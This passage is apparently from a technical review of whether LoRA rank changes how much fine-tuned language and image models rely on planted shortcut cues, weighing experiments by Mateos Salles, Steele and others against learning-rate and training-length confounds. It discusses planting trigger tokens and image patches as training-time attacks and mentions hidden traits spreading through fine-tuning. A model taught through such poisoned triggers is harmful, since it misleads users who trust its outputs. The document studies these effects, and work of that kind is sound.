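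Reviews that are exceptions to the cue continue to influence training. If the date makes the model 98% sure of the wrong label, that review has 49 times the influence of an ordinary one, so one such review in 50 balances the other 49. The worked example also leaves this out, because it has a fixed target and no individual examples. Whether a low-rank update can respond to the exceptions is a separate question from whether it learns the cue first.

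### Mateos Salles's projection model

In experiments, a higher LoRA rank increased the cue gap when each marked review had one date but reduced it when each had many dates. Mateos Salles proposed a model of competing directions to explain these results.

The model has a frozen network that turns a text x into a list of d numbers, φ(x). Each class y has a weight vector w_y, and the classifier picks the class for which the product of w_y and φ(x) is largest. Planting a cue changes φ(x) to

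φ(x) + αψ

where ψ is a fixed cue direction and α is the strength of the planted signal. A second direction, u, stands for the real task. LoRA adds U_y v_y to each weight vector, where U_y has d rows and r columns and v_y has r entries. P_r is the projection onto the r-dimensional subspace that the adapter can use, and the representability of a direction v is

a_v(r) = ‖P_r v‖

The representability of a direction of length 1 is 1 if the adapter can represent it fully and 0 if it cannot represent it at all. The cue's representability levels off at rank 1, while the task's keeps growing with rank because the task direction u is shorthand for many directions. The cue's gradient is proportional to αp, where p is the share of examples that carry the cue, and the task's gradient has a roughly constant size.

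In the light regime, each marked example has a single planted token, and learning this cue alone brings the training loss close to its minimum. A higher rank would let the adapter learn more of the task, but doing so would hardly reduce the loss. The adapter therefore learns mostly the cue, and a higher rank lets it represent the cue more cleanly, which increases its reliance on it. In the aggressive regime, each marked text receives planted tokens equal to 10% of its original token count. The model learns the cue early, the gradient from the cue fades, and the remaining loss comes from the task. A higher-rank adapter can then learn more of the task and rely less on the cue, so only this regime supports the view that a low rank does harm.

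Mateos Salles writes, "We do not claim this framework constitutes a formal proof". Several of its steps are assumptions:

- A planted token shifts φ(x) in about the same direction whatever the surrounding text.
- The pretrained classifier does not already use the cue. Mateos Salles supports this with the finding that single words rarely predict the label in clean datasets, which is a fact about the data and not about the classifier's weights.
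- The cue's gradients are nearly identical across examples, so one direction captures almost all of them.
- The cue is enough to minimise the loss in the light regime but not in the aggressive one.

The argument depends mostly on the last assumption, which the experiments do not obviously justify. In the main comparison, half the training examples carried the cue in both regimes, which differed only in the number of tokens planted per example. It is therefore unclear why the cue should explain the data in one regime and not in the other. The results in the light regime also conflict with the claim about representability. If rank 1 already captures the cue almost completely, a higher rank cannot represent it much more cleanly.

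The model's treatment of rank has another problem. The change to each class's weights is a single vector, and if U_y is trainable, U_y v_y can equal any vector even at rank 1. Rank therefore limits the change only if the subspace is fixed in advance. But a random one-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space captures on average 1/4,096 of a cue direction's squared length, so how well the update can represent the cue would not level off at rank 1. Rank does limit the changes LoRA can make to matrices inside a network, but the model's equations do not describe those matrices.

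Mateos Salles extends the model to CLIP, which trains by bringing each image's representation closer to that of its caption. The captions never mention a planted patch, so they act as fixed anchors, and relying on the patch risks pulling the image away from its caption. This argument also assumes that the patch appears on images of more than one class. If it appeared on only one, moving every patched image towards that class's caption would reduce the training loss.

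### Simplicity bias and low-rank weights

Research on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest features that fit their training data, supports this view more broadly. Some of it defines simplicity in terms of rank. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) call a network biased if its output depends on only a few directions of its input even though another accurate classifier could be trained on the remaining directions. They prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can end up this way. If a straight boundary on one feature separates the classes, the trained network uses only that feature, even if many others could separate them with a more complicated boundary.

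They tested this on Waterbirds by training a small network on 2,048 features from a frozen, pretrained image model. Its first layer became close to low-rank during training. They then built inputs that took the layer's three strongest directions from one image and everything else from another. The network predicted the label of the image that supplied the three directions with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 91.9% on unmixed inputs. It therefore made almost no use of the other 2,045 directions, even though training had no rank limit. When they started training from larger weights, the first layer kept a high rank but the predictions still depended on only six directions, so a high-rank weight matrix can still implement a simple rule.

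Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, blocked a network's strongest singular directions to test whether they hold the simple feature. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck, so either half could predict the label. An ordinary four-layer network used only the digit, and the two strongest singular directions in its first layer were digit detectors. Yunis then retrained the network from scratch many times, each time preventing every layer from using its three strongest input directions from every earlier round. In the early rounds, swapping the digits produced errors on nearly 100% of test images, and swapping the photographs made no difference. In later rounds, swapping the photographs produced errors on more than 70%.

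This is good evidence that the shortcut occupied the strongest directions in that network. However, the dataset paired about the easiest possible image feature with a much harder one, and the method failed on larger image classifiers. Yunis also found that networks trained on random labels had higher-rank weights than networks trained on true labels, which fits the protective view's claim that memorising takes more directions than learning a general rule.

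Dragutinović and colleagues trained image networks on handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position revealed the label. They varied the strength of this cue and compared ordinary gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that gives every singular direction of a training step roughly equal strength. In the worked example, equalising the directions would cut the strong cue's share of squared strength from 50% to 10% and raise the weak cue's from 3% to 10%.

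In the experiment, when the pixel was faint, gradient descent reached higher accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel, because it learned the stronger feature, the digit, first. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better. With the same architecture and task, a preference for strong directions helped or hurt depending on the pixel's brightness. The networks were trained from scratch with no rank limit, so the experiment supports the algebra but not any particular claim about LoRA.

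### Examples whose labels people dispute

If a low-rank update learns the dominant pattern first and has little room for anything else, the model should do poorly on examples that do not fit the pattern. Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, studied examples that may behave this way, those whose labels people disagree on. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. 100 people had labeled each of about 3,100 sentence pairs from the SNLI and MNLI datasets. Annotation entropy measures how much they disagreed. It is 0 when all 100 agree, and when they split evenly it is 0.69 for two labels and 1.10 for three. Steele called pairs below 0.4 clean and pairs at 0.7 or above contested. About a quarter of the 1,514 SNLI pairs fell into each group.

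Steele trained six models, ranging from DistilBERT (66 million weights) to Qwen2.5-3B, on 80% of the pairs from one dataset plus 20,000 ordinary pairs from the same source, using the majority's label as the correct answer. Steele trained LoRA adapters of rank 4 and 16 on all six models, and also tested ranks from 1 to 32 on RoBERTa and BERT. Steele fully fine-tuned only the four smallest models.

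Under LoRA, the average loss on contested pairs rose during training in all six models, while the loss on clean pairs generally fell. With BERT at rank 16 on SNLI, the loss rose by 0.16 on contested pairs and fell by 0.29 on clean ones. Under full fine-tuning, the loss fell on both groups. Steele attributes the difference to the rank limit, arguing that fitting the pairs people agree on makes the adapter fit the others worse.

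The study also correlated each pair's entropy with its average loss over training. The correlation was positive in all 25 combinations of model, dataset and method, ranging from 0.06 to 0.43, and 21 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. It was higher at higher ranks and highest under full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa on SNLI, it was 0.31 at rank 4, 0.35 at rank 16 and 0.43 with full fine-tuning. Models learn disputed pairs more slowly with or without a rank limit, so the evidence against LoRA is the rising loss, not the correlation.

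Steele ruled out the possibility that the rise occurs because the majority label is a poor target when people disagree. Training on the full distribution of the 100 labels gave an increase of 0.176, compared with 0.170 for training on the majority label.

Slow learning is harder to rule out. Every run, including full fine-tuning, used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that lower ranks need larger learning rates, and that hidden traits spread less at higher ranks once the learning rate is tuned. In Steele's study, BERT at rank 1 never got above chance, and RoBERTa's accuracy was 54% at rank 4, compared with 67% under full fine-tuning with the same random seed. The LoRA models may have stopped at a stage that full fine-tuning passed through, where a model is more confident in general but has not yet fitted the difficult pairs.

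Some of Steele's other results fit this explanation better than they fit the rank limit. If the limit caused the rise, relaxing it should make the rise smaller, but for Qwen2.5-3B the rise grew from 0.098 at rank 4 to 0.131 at rank 16. IA³, a method that trains scaling factors instead of low-rank matrices, produced no rise, which Steele takes as a sign that the effect is specific to LoRA. But IA³ reduced the loss on clean pairs by only 0.15, so that model had learned little overall.

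Steele also measured whether clean and contested pairs push the weights in the same direction. In a single RoBERTa run at rank 4, their gradients stayed closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. Under full fine-tuning, the similarity started at about 0.95 and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 after about 800 steps. Steele concludes that the low-rank subspace is too small to serve both groups, even though they push in similar directions. A model still early in its training would also be expected to show high similarity. Under either explanation, this does not look like a direct conflict, in which one group pushes towards a cue and the other away from it.

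Disputed examples are a poor stand-in for exceptions to a shortcut. People can easily label a water bird on land, so an exception of that kind would have an annotation entropy near zero. The same is true of sentence pairs. If a model has learned that "not" signals a contradiction, the pair "The man is asleep" and "The man is not awake" is an exception, but nearly everyone would agree that the first sentence implies the second, so the pair would count as clean. Steele notes that clean pairs may partly match known shortcuts in these datasets. If so, the clean group would contain both examples that follow a shortcut and clear exceptions to it.

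Exceptions and contested pairs both go against what the model has learned from the majority. Yang and Dziugaite (2023) prove in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* that a network's outputs can separate the examples with a spurious feature early in training. Exceptions should therefore stand out early, often with a high loss, as contested pairs do. But a high loss can also come from a labelling error or a difficult sentence. Annotation entropy is a loose guide even to difficulty, since a standard method based on the model's own confidence classed only 33% of the contested pairs as hard to learn.

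A model can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut, such as water birds on land, as the large networks of Sagawa and colleagues did. A falling training loss on exceptions therefore would not prove that the model had dropped the shortcut. A direct test would track both training loss and test accuracy on known exceptions, with the learning rate tuned separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning.

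## The view that rank alone decides little

Changing the rank of a LoRA adapter also changes how much it can store, how long it can keep learning and, often, the best learning rate for it. People who hold the third view think these other changes explain many reported effects of rank. They expect the training data and the model's pretrained features to matter more. Lovering and colleagues could roughly predict, without using rank, how many counterexamples a pretrained model needed before it stopped relying on a cue. The training objective can matter too. Mateos Salles found that CLIP's usual objective of matching images with captions largely protected it from planted cues, whereas fine-tuning its image encoder as a classifier did not.

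### The learning rate

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, worked out how the best learning rate depends on rank. With LoRA's standard starting values, each training step moves every entry of A and B by about the learning rate η. In a wide layer, the resulting change in the layer's output is proportional to

η² × (α/r) × r × n

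where n is the layer's width. For training to neither stall nor blow up, this quantity has to stay about the same size at every rank. If the user sets α to r or 2r, as is common, α/r is constant and η has to shrink in proportion to 1/√r, so four times the rank needs half the learning rate. If α is fixed instead, the two r's cancel and the best rate hardly depends on rank. The derivation uses a simplified version of Adam and a single training example, but tests on language and image models mostly followed both rules. With α fixed, the lowest ranks did best at slightly lower rates.

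Fixing α does not weaken high-rank updates at the start of training, even though α/r falls as the rank rises. BA is a sum of r rank-1 pieces, so dividing by r turns the sum into an average. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, showed that the expected first change to this average is the same at every rank. In the company's experiments, the early learning curves at different ranks were so similar that the researchers worried a bug was making the program ignore the rank.

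With α/r constant, the best learning rate at rank 1 is about eight times the best rate at rank 64. An experiment that uses the rank-64 rate at every rank will undertrain its rank-1 adapter. If it uses the rank-1 rate instead, training may diverge at rank 64, since Chen and colleagues found that even doubling the best rate could make training diverge.

Undertraining can make a low rank look either protective or harmful, even when rank itself has no effect. Suppose an adapter of any rank learns the cue in 100 steps and the task in 1,000 at the right learning rate, and takes eight times as long at an eighth of that rate. Suppose also that a rank-64 adapter is trained at the right rate and a rank-1 adapter at an eighth of it. After 500 steps, the rank-64 adapter has learned only the cue and the rank-1 adapter has learned neither, so low rank seems to protect. After 1,600 steps, the rank-64 adapter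 has learned both and the rank-1 adapter only the cue, so low rank seems to do harm.

Many LoRA studies leave this possibility open. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate. They then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants. In one sweep with Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, plain LoRA's accuracy on maths problems was 6.9% at the lowest learning rate, 20.5% at the best and zero at the highest. When each method used its own best rate, the differences between methods shrank to about two points or less. In more than 3,000 experiments, He and colleagues also found LoRA more sensitive to the learning rate than to other settings. However, Lee and colleagues found that even after tuning, the best achievable accuracy rose with rank.

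### Steps, layers and checkpoints

Adapters of different ranks do not fit the data equally well after the same number of training steps. Thinking Machines found that low-rank adapters at first kept pace with full fine-tuning and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. A short experiment could therefore show no difference between ranks even when longer training would produce a large one.

The choice of layers can matter more than the rank. On Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines compared a rank-256 adapter on the attention layers with a rank-128 adapter on the MLP layers, each with about 250 million trained parameters. The attention adapter did clearly worse despite its higher rank. Two studies that both use rank 16 may therefore have trained adapters with very different abilities if they adapted different layers. The comparison measured only loss, so it doesn't show whether adapters on one kind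 of layer pick up shortcut cues more readily.

In some of Thinking Machines' experiments, large batch sizes (more examples per training step) hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. They attribute this to LoRA training a product of two matrices instead of one matrix. A gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning at a large batch size may therefore have nothing to do with the rank limit.

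Researchers also have to decide which checkpoint, or saved stage of training, to evaluate. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) describe earlier reports that parameter-efficient methods matched full fine-tuning. Those reports used the same data to choose a checkpoint and to measure its accuracy. A later study used separate data for the two steps and 10 to 20 random seeds (repeated runs that differ only in their random choices), and found that LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

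If a cue is planted in the validation data as well as the training data, the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy may be the one that relies on the cue most. If models learn the cue earlier at one rank than at another, the choice of checkpoint can create or hide a difference between the ranks.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines ran its main experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 language models, using one dataset of instructions and one of worked reasoning. It tried ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each condition. High-rank LoRA reached about the same loss as full fine-tuning, but its best learning rate was about ten times higher. Using the same learning rate for both methods, as Steele did in the study of disputed labels, therefore puts at least one of them at a disadvantage.

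LoRA matched full fine-tuning only when the adapter covered all the layers, especially the MLP layers, which contain most of a model's weights. It also needed more trainable parameters than there was information to learn.

In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own attempts, even rank 1 met the second condition. Thinking Machines estimates that the method it used learns about one bit per attempt. Training on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each therefore provides about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. In these experiments, rank-1 LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning.

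Thinking Machines also suggests why the two methods learn so similarly. Early fine-tuning can be described by how much a training step on one example changes the model's prediction on another. If LoRA is applied to all the layers, these changes are approximately the same as in full fine-tuning. This is probably the best theoretical argument for the third view, because it implies that training on one dated review would affect predictions on other dated reviews about equally under both methods. But the approximation holds only for small changes, and low-rank adapters eventually run out of capacity.

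The experiments measured log loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and the rewards for correct answers. They did not test reliance on cues, and two models can match on both measures yet differ greatly in how much they rely on a cue.

### A controlled comparison on prompt safety

Alderete and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on classifying users' prompts to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. They used two versions of Ettin, a language model with about 400 million weights, both pretrained on the same data. The encoder version reads a whole text at once, and the decoder version reads from left to right and can generate text. The LoRA adapters had rank 16 and covered all the linear layers. They ran most conditions with 15 seeds and mainly measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts.

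At learning rates taken from earlier work, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% on the encoder and LoRA 82.6%, but this gap came from the learning rate. Alderete and colleagues tried six rates for each method and chose the best on separate validation data. For both methods, it was a quarter of the original rate. In new runs at these rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, which met the standard for equivalence they had set in advance, a difference of less than two points. LoRA's results also varied much less between seeds.

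On the decoder, the task format mattered more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning:

| What the decoder learned to produce | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A label from an added classification layer | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| The word "safe" or "unsafe" | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| The word, then a one-sentence reason | 82.7% | 82.6% |

The model gave its verdict before the reason, so the reason could only have helped during training. To find out why it helped LoRA, Alderete and colleagues replaced the reasons in the training data with other text. A fixed sentence of similar length gave no benefit. Reasons written for other prompts with the same label kept 60% of the gain, and reasons from prompts with any label kept 42%. The benefit therefore depended on the content of the reasons, but only partly on their matching the prompt. The learning rate may also explain part of the gain,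 because Alderete and colleagues did not fully tune the decoder. Halving LoRA's rate raised the accuracy of the version without reasons by 1.7 points.

This is good evidence that the training setup can cause gaps between LoRA and full fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about rank, which stayed at 16 throughout, and it does not show that models with similar accuracy use similar features. On test prompts like those in the training data, all the trained classifiers beat an 8-billion-weight model that was prompted without further training. But they wrongly flagged as unsafe 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 2% to 3% for the larger model.

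Reliance on alarming words could cause such errors, but Alderete and colleagues did not test for it. They suggest that repeating 3,363 unsafe prompts in the training set may have contributed. With LoRA, adding reasons cut the share of harmless prompts flagged from 66% to 29% but raised ordinary accuracy by only four points, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed most of the improvement.

### Replies from the other two views

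Supporters of the other views can reply that tuning the learning rate sometimes reveals an effect of rank instead of removing one. For hidden traits, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reported the strongest effect at middle ranks. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* found that the effect declined steadily with rank, but only once each rank had its own learning rate.

Similar accuracy on clean data can also hide an effect of rank. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) found that ranks from 4 to 512 all performed well after training on clean data but differed after training on corrupted data. Mateos Salles and colleagues found that accuracy without the planted date stayed mostly flat across ranks in the experiments where a single date made the cue gap grow with rank. If the low-rank adapters had failed to learn the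 task, their accuracy without the date should have been lower.

Rank also matters when a model has a lot to learn. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. Alderete and colleagues report that in that study ranks 16 and 64 fell short of full fine-tuning on both instructions and continued pretraining, and that rank 256 closed the gap only on instructions. Even where the two methods perform similarly, their weights can differ. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that they produce weight matrices with very different singular value structures. This makes it risky to assume that the resulting models rely on cues to the same degree, though it does not prove that they differ.

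In practice, many users change the rank without retuning the learning rate. If their model then relies on a cue, they have a problem whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the adapter is undertrained, the user needs a better learning rate or more steps, and a higher rank may not help.

### What a fair comparison needs

An experiment on rank and shortcuts should keep the data, the adapted layers and the rule for choosing checkpoints the same across ranks. It also needs the following:

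- **A learning rate tuned for each rank.** The researcher should choose it by held-out loss, using data separate from the final test. Choosing the rate that gives the largest cue gap would show how much reliance is possible at each rank, which is a different question from how much a user would normally get.
- **Similar accuracy without the cue.** Otherwise, a difference in the cue gap may only reflect how well each model learned the task. Matching accuracy is difficult if the cue itself stops the model from learning the task, because lower accuracy is then part of the harm. Training the same adapters on data without the cue would show whether each rank can learn the task at all.
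- **Full fine-tuning with the same care over tuning.** Comparing rank 1 with rank 64 can reveal an effect of rank, but it cannot show whether LoRA is more prone to shortcuts than the usual alternative.
- **Several seeds.** Alderete and colleagues cite simulations in which comparisons with one run per method reported a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones. A researcher who wants to claim that two ranks are equivalent should also decide in advance how small the difference has to be, since a few noisy runs can easily fail to detect a real effect.

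## Does lower rank change reliance on planted cues?

When researchers plant a cue, they know what the shortcut is and can test a model with and without it. Mateos Salles and colleagues did this for LoRA at several ranks and concluded that a higher rank makes a model rely more on a faint cue and less on a heavy one. Both trends appear in their data, but the heavy-cue trend mostly fades with longer training, and neither shows that LoRA is worse than full fine-tuning.

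### How the text experiments worked

The results cover six language models. Two are Snowflake's Arctic-embed models, with 22 million and 335 million weights. Two are Apple's OpenELM models (270 million and 3 billion), and two are Meta's Llama 3 models (3 billion and 8 billion). Mateos Salles and colleagues fine-tuned them with LoRA at ranks 1, 16, 32 and 64 on four classification tasks:

- IMDB film reviews, with two classes
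- financial texts, with three
- CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with five possible answers
- Bias in Bios, a set of biographies labelled with one of 28 occupations

The cue was a date, a country name or an HTML tag, placed at the beginning, at the end or at a random point in the text. It appeared only in texts of one class. Across experiments, the share of texts in that class with the cue ranged from a quarter to all of them, and the amount per text ranged from a single token to 10% of the text's length. Different texts usually received different dates, so a model had to learn to recognise dates in general. Each fine-tuned model was then tested separately on clean texts and on texts marked in the same way as the training data.

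The model in the opening example, which classified nearly every dated review as positive, was trained at rank 64 on data in which every positive review was marked with a single date. When the dates marked the negative reviews instead, the model classified 24,686 of the 25,000 dated test reviews as negative. Because the presence of a date matched the label in every training example, the model could learn to classify them without using the rest of the review. Both results come from the same rank, so they show how strong the shortcut can be but not whether rank matters.

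In the comparison between ranks, half of the texts in one class carried the cue. The paper describes this as half of the training samples, but its software applies the fraction within the chosen class, and the results are consistent with that. On the five-class questions, half of one class is a tenth of the data, and no gap exceeds 10.04 points.

This design limits the cue gap for any model, because only the marked texts differ between the two tests. If the cue turned every marked text from wrong to right, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) would rise by 25 points with two classes, 16.7 with three, 10 with five and 1.8 with 28. Dividing a gap by its maximum gives the net share of marked texts that the cue corrected, which makes the four datasets easier to compare.

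### Heavy cues

The heavy condition is the aggressive regime described earlier, with planted tokens equal to 10% of each marked text. The table gives the cue gaps on film reviews, in points. The last column shows full fine-tuning. Neither the paper nor Mateos Salles's thesis states how many tokens were planted for those results, or in what share of the reviews.

| Model | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
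|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-embed, 22M | 20.14 | 8.26 | 7.71 | 6.97 | 4.61 |
| OpenELM, 270M | 18.51 | 1.90 | 1.79 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| Arctic-embed, 335M | 11.61 | 4.59 | 4.32 | 4.02 | 4.31 |
| OpenELM, 3B | 8.64 | 2.03 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 14.79 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1.38 | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 6.23 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 | not tested |

All six models had a smaller gap at rank 64 than at rank 1. Most of the fall came between ranks 1 and 16, and no model's gap changed by more than 1.3 points from rank 16 to 64.

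The smallest model's rank-1 gap is close to that of a model that had learned only the dates. Such a model would call every dated review positive and every undated one negative, because two thirds of the undated reviews in its training data were negative, and its gap would be the full 25 points. The actual gap was 20.14 points, so adding the dates corrected the model's answers on a net 81% of the dated reviews. Without the dates, the model got at least that share of them wrong. If those reviews were typical of the positive class, its accuracy on clean reviews was about 60% at best.

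At rank 64, the dates corrected about 28% of the marked reviews. This is still a lot, but the clean accuracy could have been as high as 86%. The higher-rank adapter had evidently learned much more of the task. A user would be right to prefer it, though the figures don't show that it ignored the dates. It may have had the same tendency to follow dates as the lower-rank adapter, but needed them less often to get the right answer.

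For Llama-3-8B, the fall from 0.95 to 0.85 means the share of reviews corrected went from 3.8% to 3.4%. A model that classifies nearly all clean reviews correctly cannot have a large gap, so this small change is very weak evidence about reliance at any rank. But a large model can still have a large gap. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion weights, had a gap of 12.26 points after 7,500 steps on the same task, which means the dates corrected about half of the marked reviews.

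The results are less consistent on the other datasets. Across all four datasets, the gap was smaller at rank 64 than at rank 1 in 14 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, and larger in the other seven. On the biographies, it was larger at rank 64 for three of the four models tested.

In two of these cases, both with the 22-million-weight model, the gap at rank 1 was exactly zero. At rank 64 it was 5.89 on the financial texts and 0.85 on the biographies. OpenELM-270M's gap on the biographies went from 0.02 at rank 1 to 0.86 at rank 64. The zeros at rank 1 are not evidence of robustness. The small models trained for only 500 steps, and an adapter that has learned neither the cue nor the task gives the same answers on both tests. For example, a model that puts every text in the largest class would have a gap of zero.

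The gaps on the biographies also look small because the maximum with 28 classes is 1.8 points. A gap of 0.85 means that the cue corrected nearly half of the marked texts. On CommonSenseQA, the three smallest models had gaps between 8.99 and 10.04 at every rank, at or near the maximum of 10. They got almost every marked question right with the cue and almost every one wrong without it. As with the patched images described earlier, gaps this close to the maximum can't show whether rank has an effect. OpenELM-3B's gap rose from 4.6 points at rank 1 to 8.76 at rank 64, against the general trend, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 9.88 to 3.76.

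### Longer training

All the small models used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ at every rank. A low-rank adapter may therefore simply have been behind the others when training stopped. Mateos Salles and colleagues tested this partly, by training the smallest model for longer on film reviews with the heavy cue:

| Rank | After 500 steps | After 5,000 steps | After 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.14 | 6.95 | 5.27 |
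| 16 | 8.26 | 5.07 | 4.46 |
| 32 | 7.71 | 4.72 | 4.50 |
| 64 | 6.97 | 4.26 | 4.34 |

They stress, correctly, that the gap never disappears and that higher ranks still do better. But the difference between ranks 1 and 64 falls from 13.2 points to 0.9 as training continues. After 5,000 steps, the rank-1 adapter has almost exactly the gap that the rank-64 adapter had after 500. So for this model, most of the apparent effect of rank reflected how far training had progressed.

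A gap of four to five points remains at every rank. Longer training let the low-rank adapter catch up on the task, but it did not stop any adapter from using the dates. This is expected, because the dates were still perfectly reliable wherever they appeared in the training data.

The larger models trained until convergence, according to the paper, and the two Llama models show almost no rank trend on film reviews. OpenELM-3B is harder to explain this way, because it fell from 8.64 points at rank 1 to 2.03 at rank 16. Its rank-1 adapter may have settled at a poor solution, or the learning rate may not have suited it, and there was no separate learning-rate search at each rank to tell which.

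### Faint cues

The 22-million-weight model's gap on film reviews grew with rank in the light condition, where each marked text had one planted token. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed mostly flat, so this result is better evidence for an effect of rank than the result from the heavy condition.

The 335-million-weight model shows that the trend depends on the cue:

| Single planted token | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
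|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country name | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| Date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |

A higher rank increased the gap for country names and HTML tags but slightly reduced it for dates, wherever the date appeared in the review. Mateos Salles and colleagues call the dates an outlier. A plausible reason is that almost nothing else in a review looks like a planted date such as 2014-09-25, whereas film reviews mention countries and the raw IMDB texts contain HTML line breaks. An adapter therefore has to distinguish planted country names and tags from ordinary ones or respond to some false signals.

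If so, whether a higher rank helps or hurts depends on how strong the cue is relative to the task. Heavy use of country names as the cue also reverses the trend, from 8.25 points at rank 1 to 3.92 at rank 64. A rank-1 adapter learns a strong cue and little else, but when the cue is weak, it learns the task first and uses the cue only slightly. This agrees with the earlier ten-direction example, in which a low rank kept a strong cue and dropped a weak one.

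Undertraining at a shared learning rate would produce the same pattern even if the adapter had enough capacity. If the rank-1 adapter learns more slowly, training would end after it had learned the strong cue but not the task, or the task but not the weak cue. Mateos Salles's projection model explains the reversal by what the adapter can represent, but these experiments can't separate that from what it had time to learn. Training the rank-1 adapter on single country names for much longer would test this by showing whether its gap rises to the rank-64 level, but the longer runs used only the heavy cue.

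Results with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately, also suggest that rank 1 is the special case. On film reviews, with the smallest model and dates as cues, a single date gave gaps of 2.23, 6.50, 6.26 and 5.74 at the four ranks, while many dates gave gaps of 14.34, 6.66, 6.16 and 6.18. At rank 1, the gap was more than six times as large with many dates as with one, but from rank 16 upwards the number of dates hardly mattered.

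Mateos Salles and colleagues also measured the entropy of the models' attention, which determines how much weight a model gives to each part of a text. Entropy is lower when attention is concentrated on a few tokens. For one positive review containing a single date, entropy in one part of the smallest model was 6.63 at rank 1 and 7.05 at rank 64. Attention was therefore more concentrated at rank 1 than at rank 64, although the accuracy gaps suggest that the model relied on the date less at rank 1. One review is too little evidence for a general conclusion, and attention to a token is not the same as reliance on it, but the example shows that the answer can depend on the measure.

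The share of predictions that flip when the cue points to the wrong class would settle the question. Mateos Salles reports this flip rate for LoRA on film reviews only at rank 16, so we can't tell from these experiments whether it rises or falls with rank.

### Full fine-tuning on the same reviews

The paper's title warns LoRA users in particular, and Mateos Salles and colleagues write in the abstract that LoRA setups that use fewer resources are more vulnerable to aggressive attacks. The abstract's claim compares LoRA setups with each other. Checking whether the title is right to single out LoRA requires results from full fine-tuning, where the gaps on film reviews were 4.61, 4.31, 1.46, 14.79 and 6.23 points for the five models tested.

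If those runs used the heavy cue, full fine-tuning produced a smaller gap than LoRA at any rank for the two smallest models, but a much larger gap for the two 3-billion-parameter models. OpenELM-3B had a gap of 14.79 points after full fine-tuning and 8.64 in its worst LoRA run. Llama-3.2-3B had gaps of 6.23 and 1.38 points, respectively.

The missing information matters most for the 335-million-weight model. Its full fine-tuning gap of 4.31 is larger than any of its LoRA gaps with a single date, but falls in the middle of its LoRA gaps with many dates. LoRA would look slightly better if full fine-tuning used a single date, and about equal if it used many. The meaning of a gap also depends on the share of reviews that were marked. A gap of 14.79 means that the cue corrected 59% of the marked reviews if half of the positive class carried it, but 30% if the whole class did.

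The paper also does not report the learning rate for the full fine-tuning runs, and an unsuitable rate may explain the two large gaps. These figures show that a model can still learn a planted cue under full fine-tuning. They do not support the idea that LoRA is generally worse, and the results for the larger models somewhat favor LoRA.

### Patches on images

In the experiments with CLIP's image encoder described earlier, the share of a class's images that carried a coloured patch affected the gap far more than the LoRA rank did. When all of them carried a patch, the gap was at or near its maximum at every rank. When Mateos Salles marked smaller shares, it nearly disappeared. With patches on one class, the gap was at most 0.2 points when half of the class's images were marked and at most 0.4 when three quarters were. With a different patch on each of five classes, it was between 2.6 and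 3.3 points when three quarters were marked.

Even a minority of images without patches was apparently enough to keep the encoder using features of the object. When every training image of a class had a patch, the absence of a patch ruled out that class in the training data, and the model failed on clean images of the class.

Mateos Salles also trained a linear probe, which fits a simple classifier to the encoder's output without changing the encoder. When every image of the chosen classes carried a patch, the probe's gap was 3.8 points with one class, 27.9 with five and 16.7 with ten. LoRA's gap with ten classes was 77.2 points at rank 1 and between 87.8 and 89.4 at higher ranks. Adapting the encoder therefore made the collapse much worse. When a smaller share of those images carried the patch, the probe's gaps were equal to LoRA's or slightly larger, so more freedom to change the model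 did not always increase reliance on the patch.

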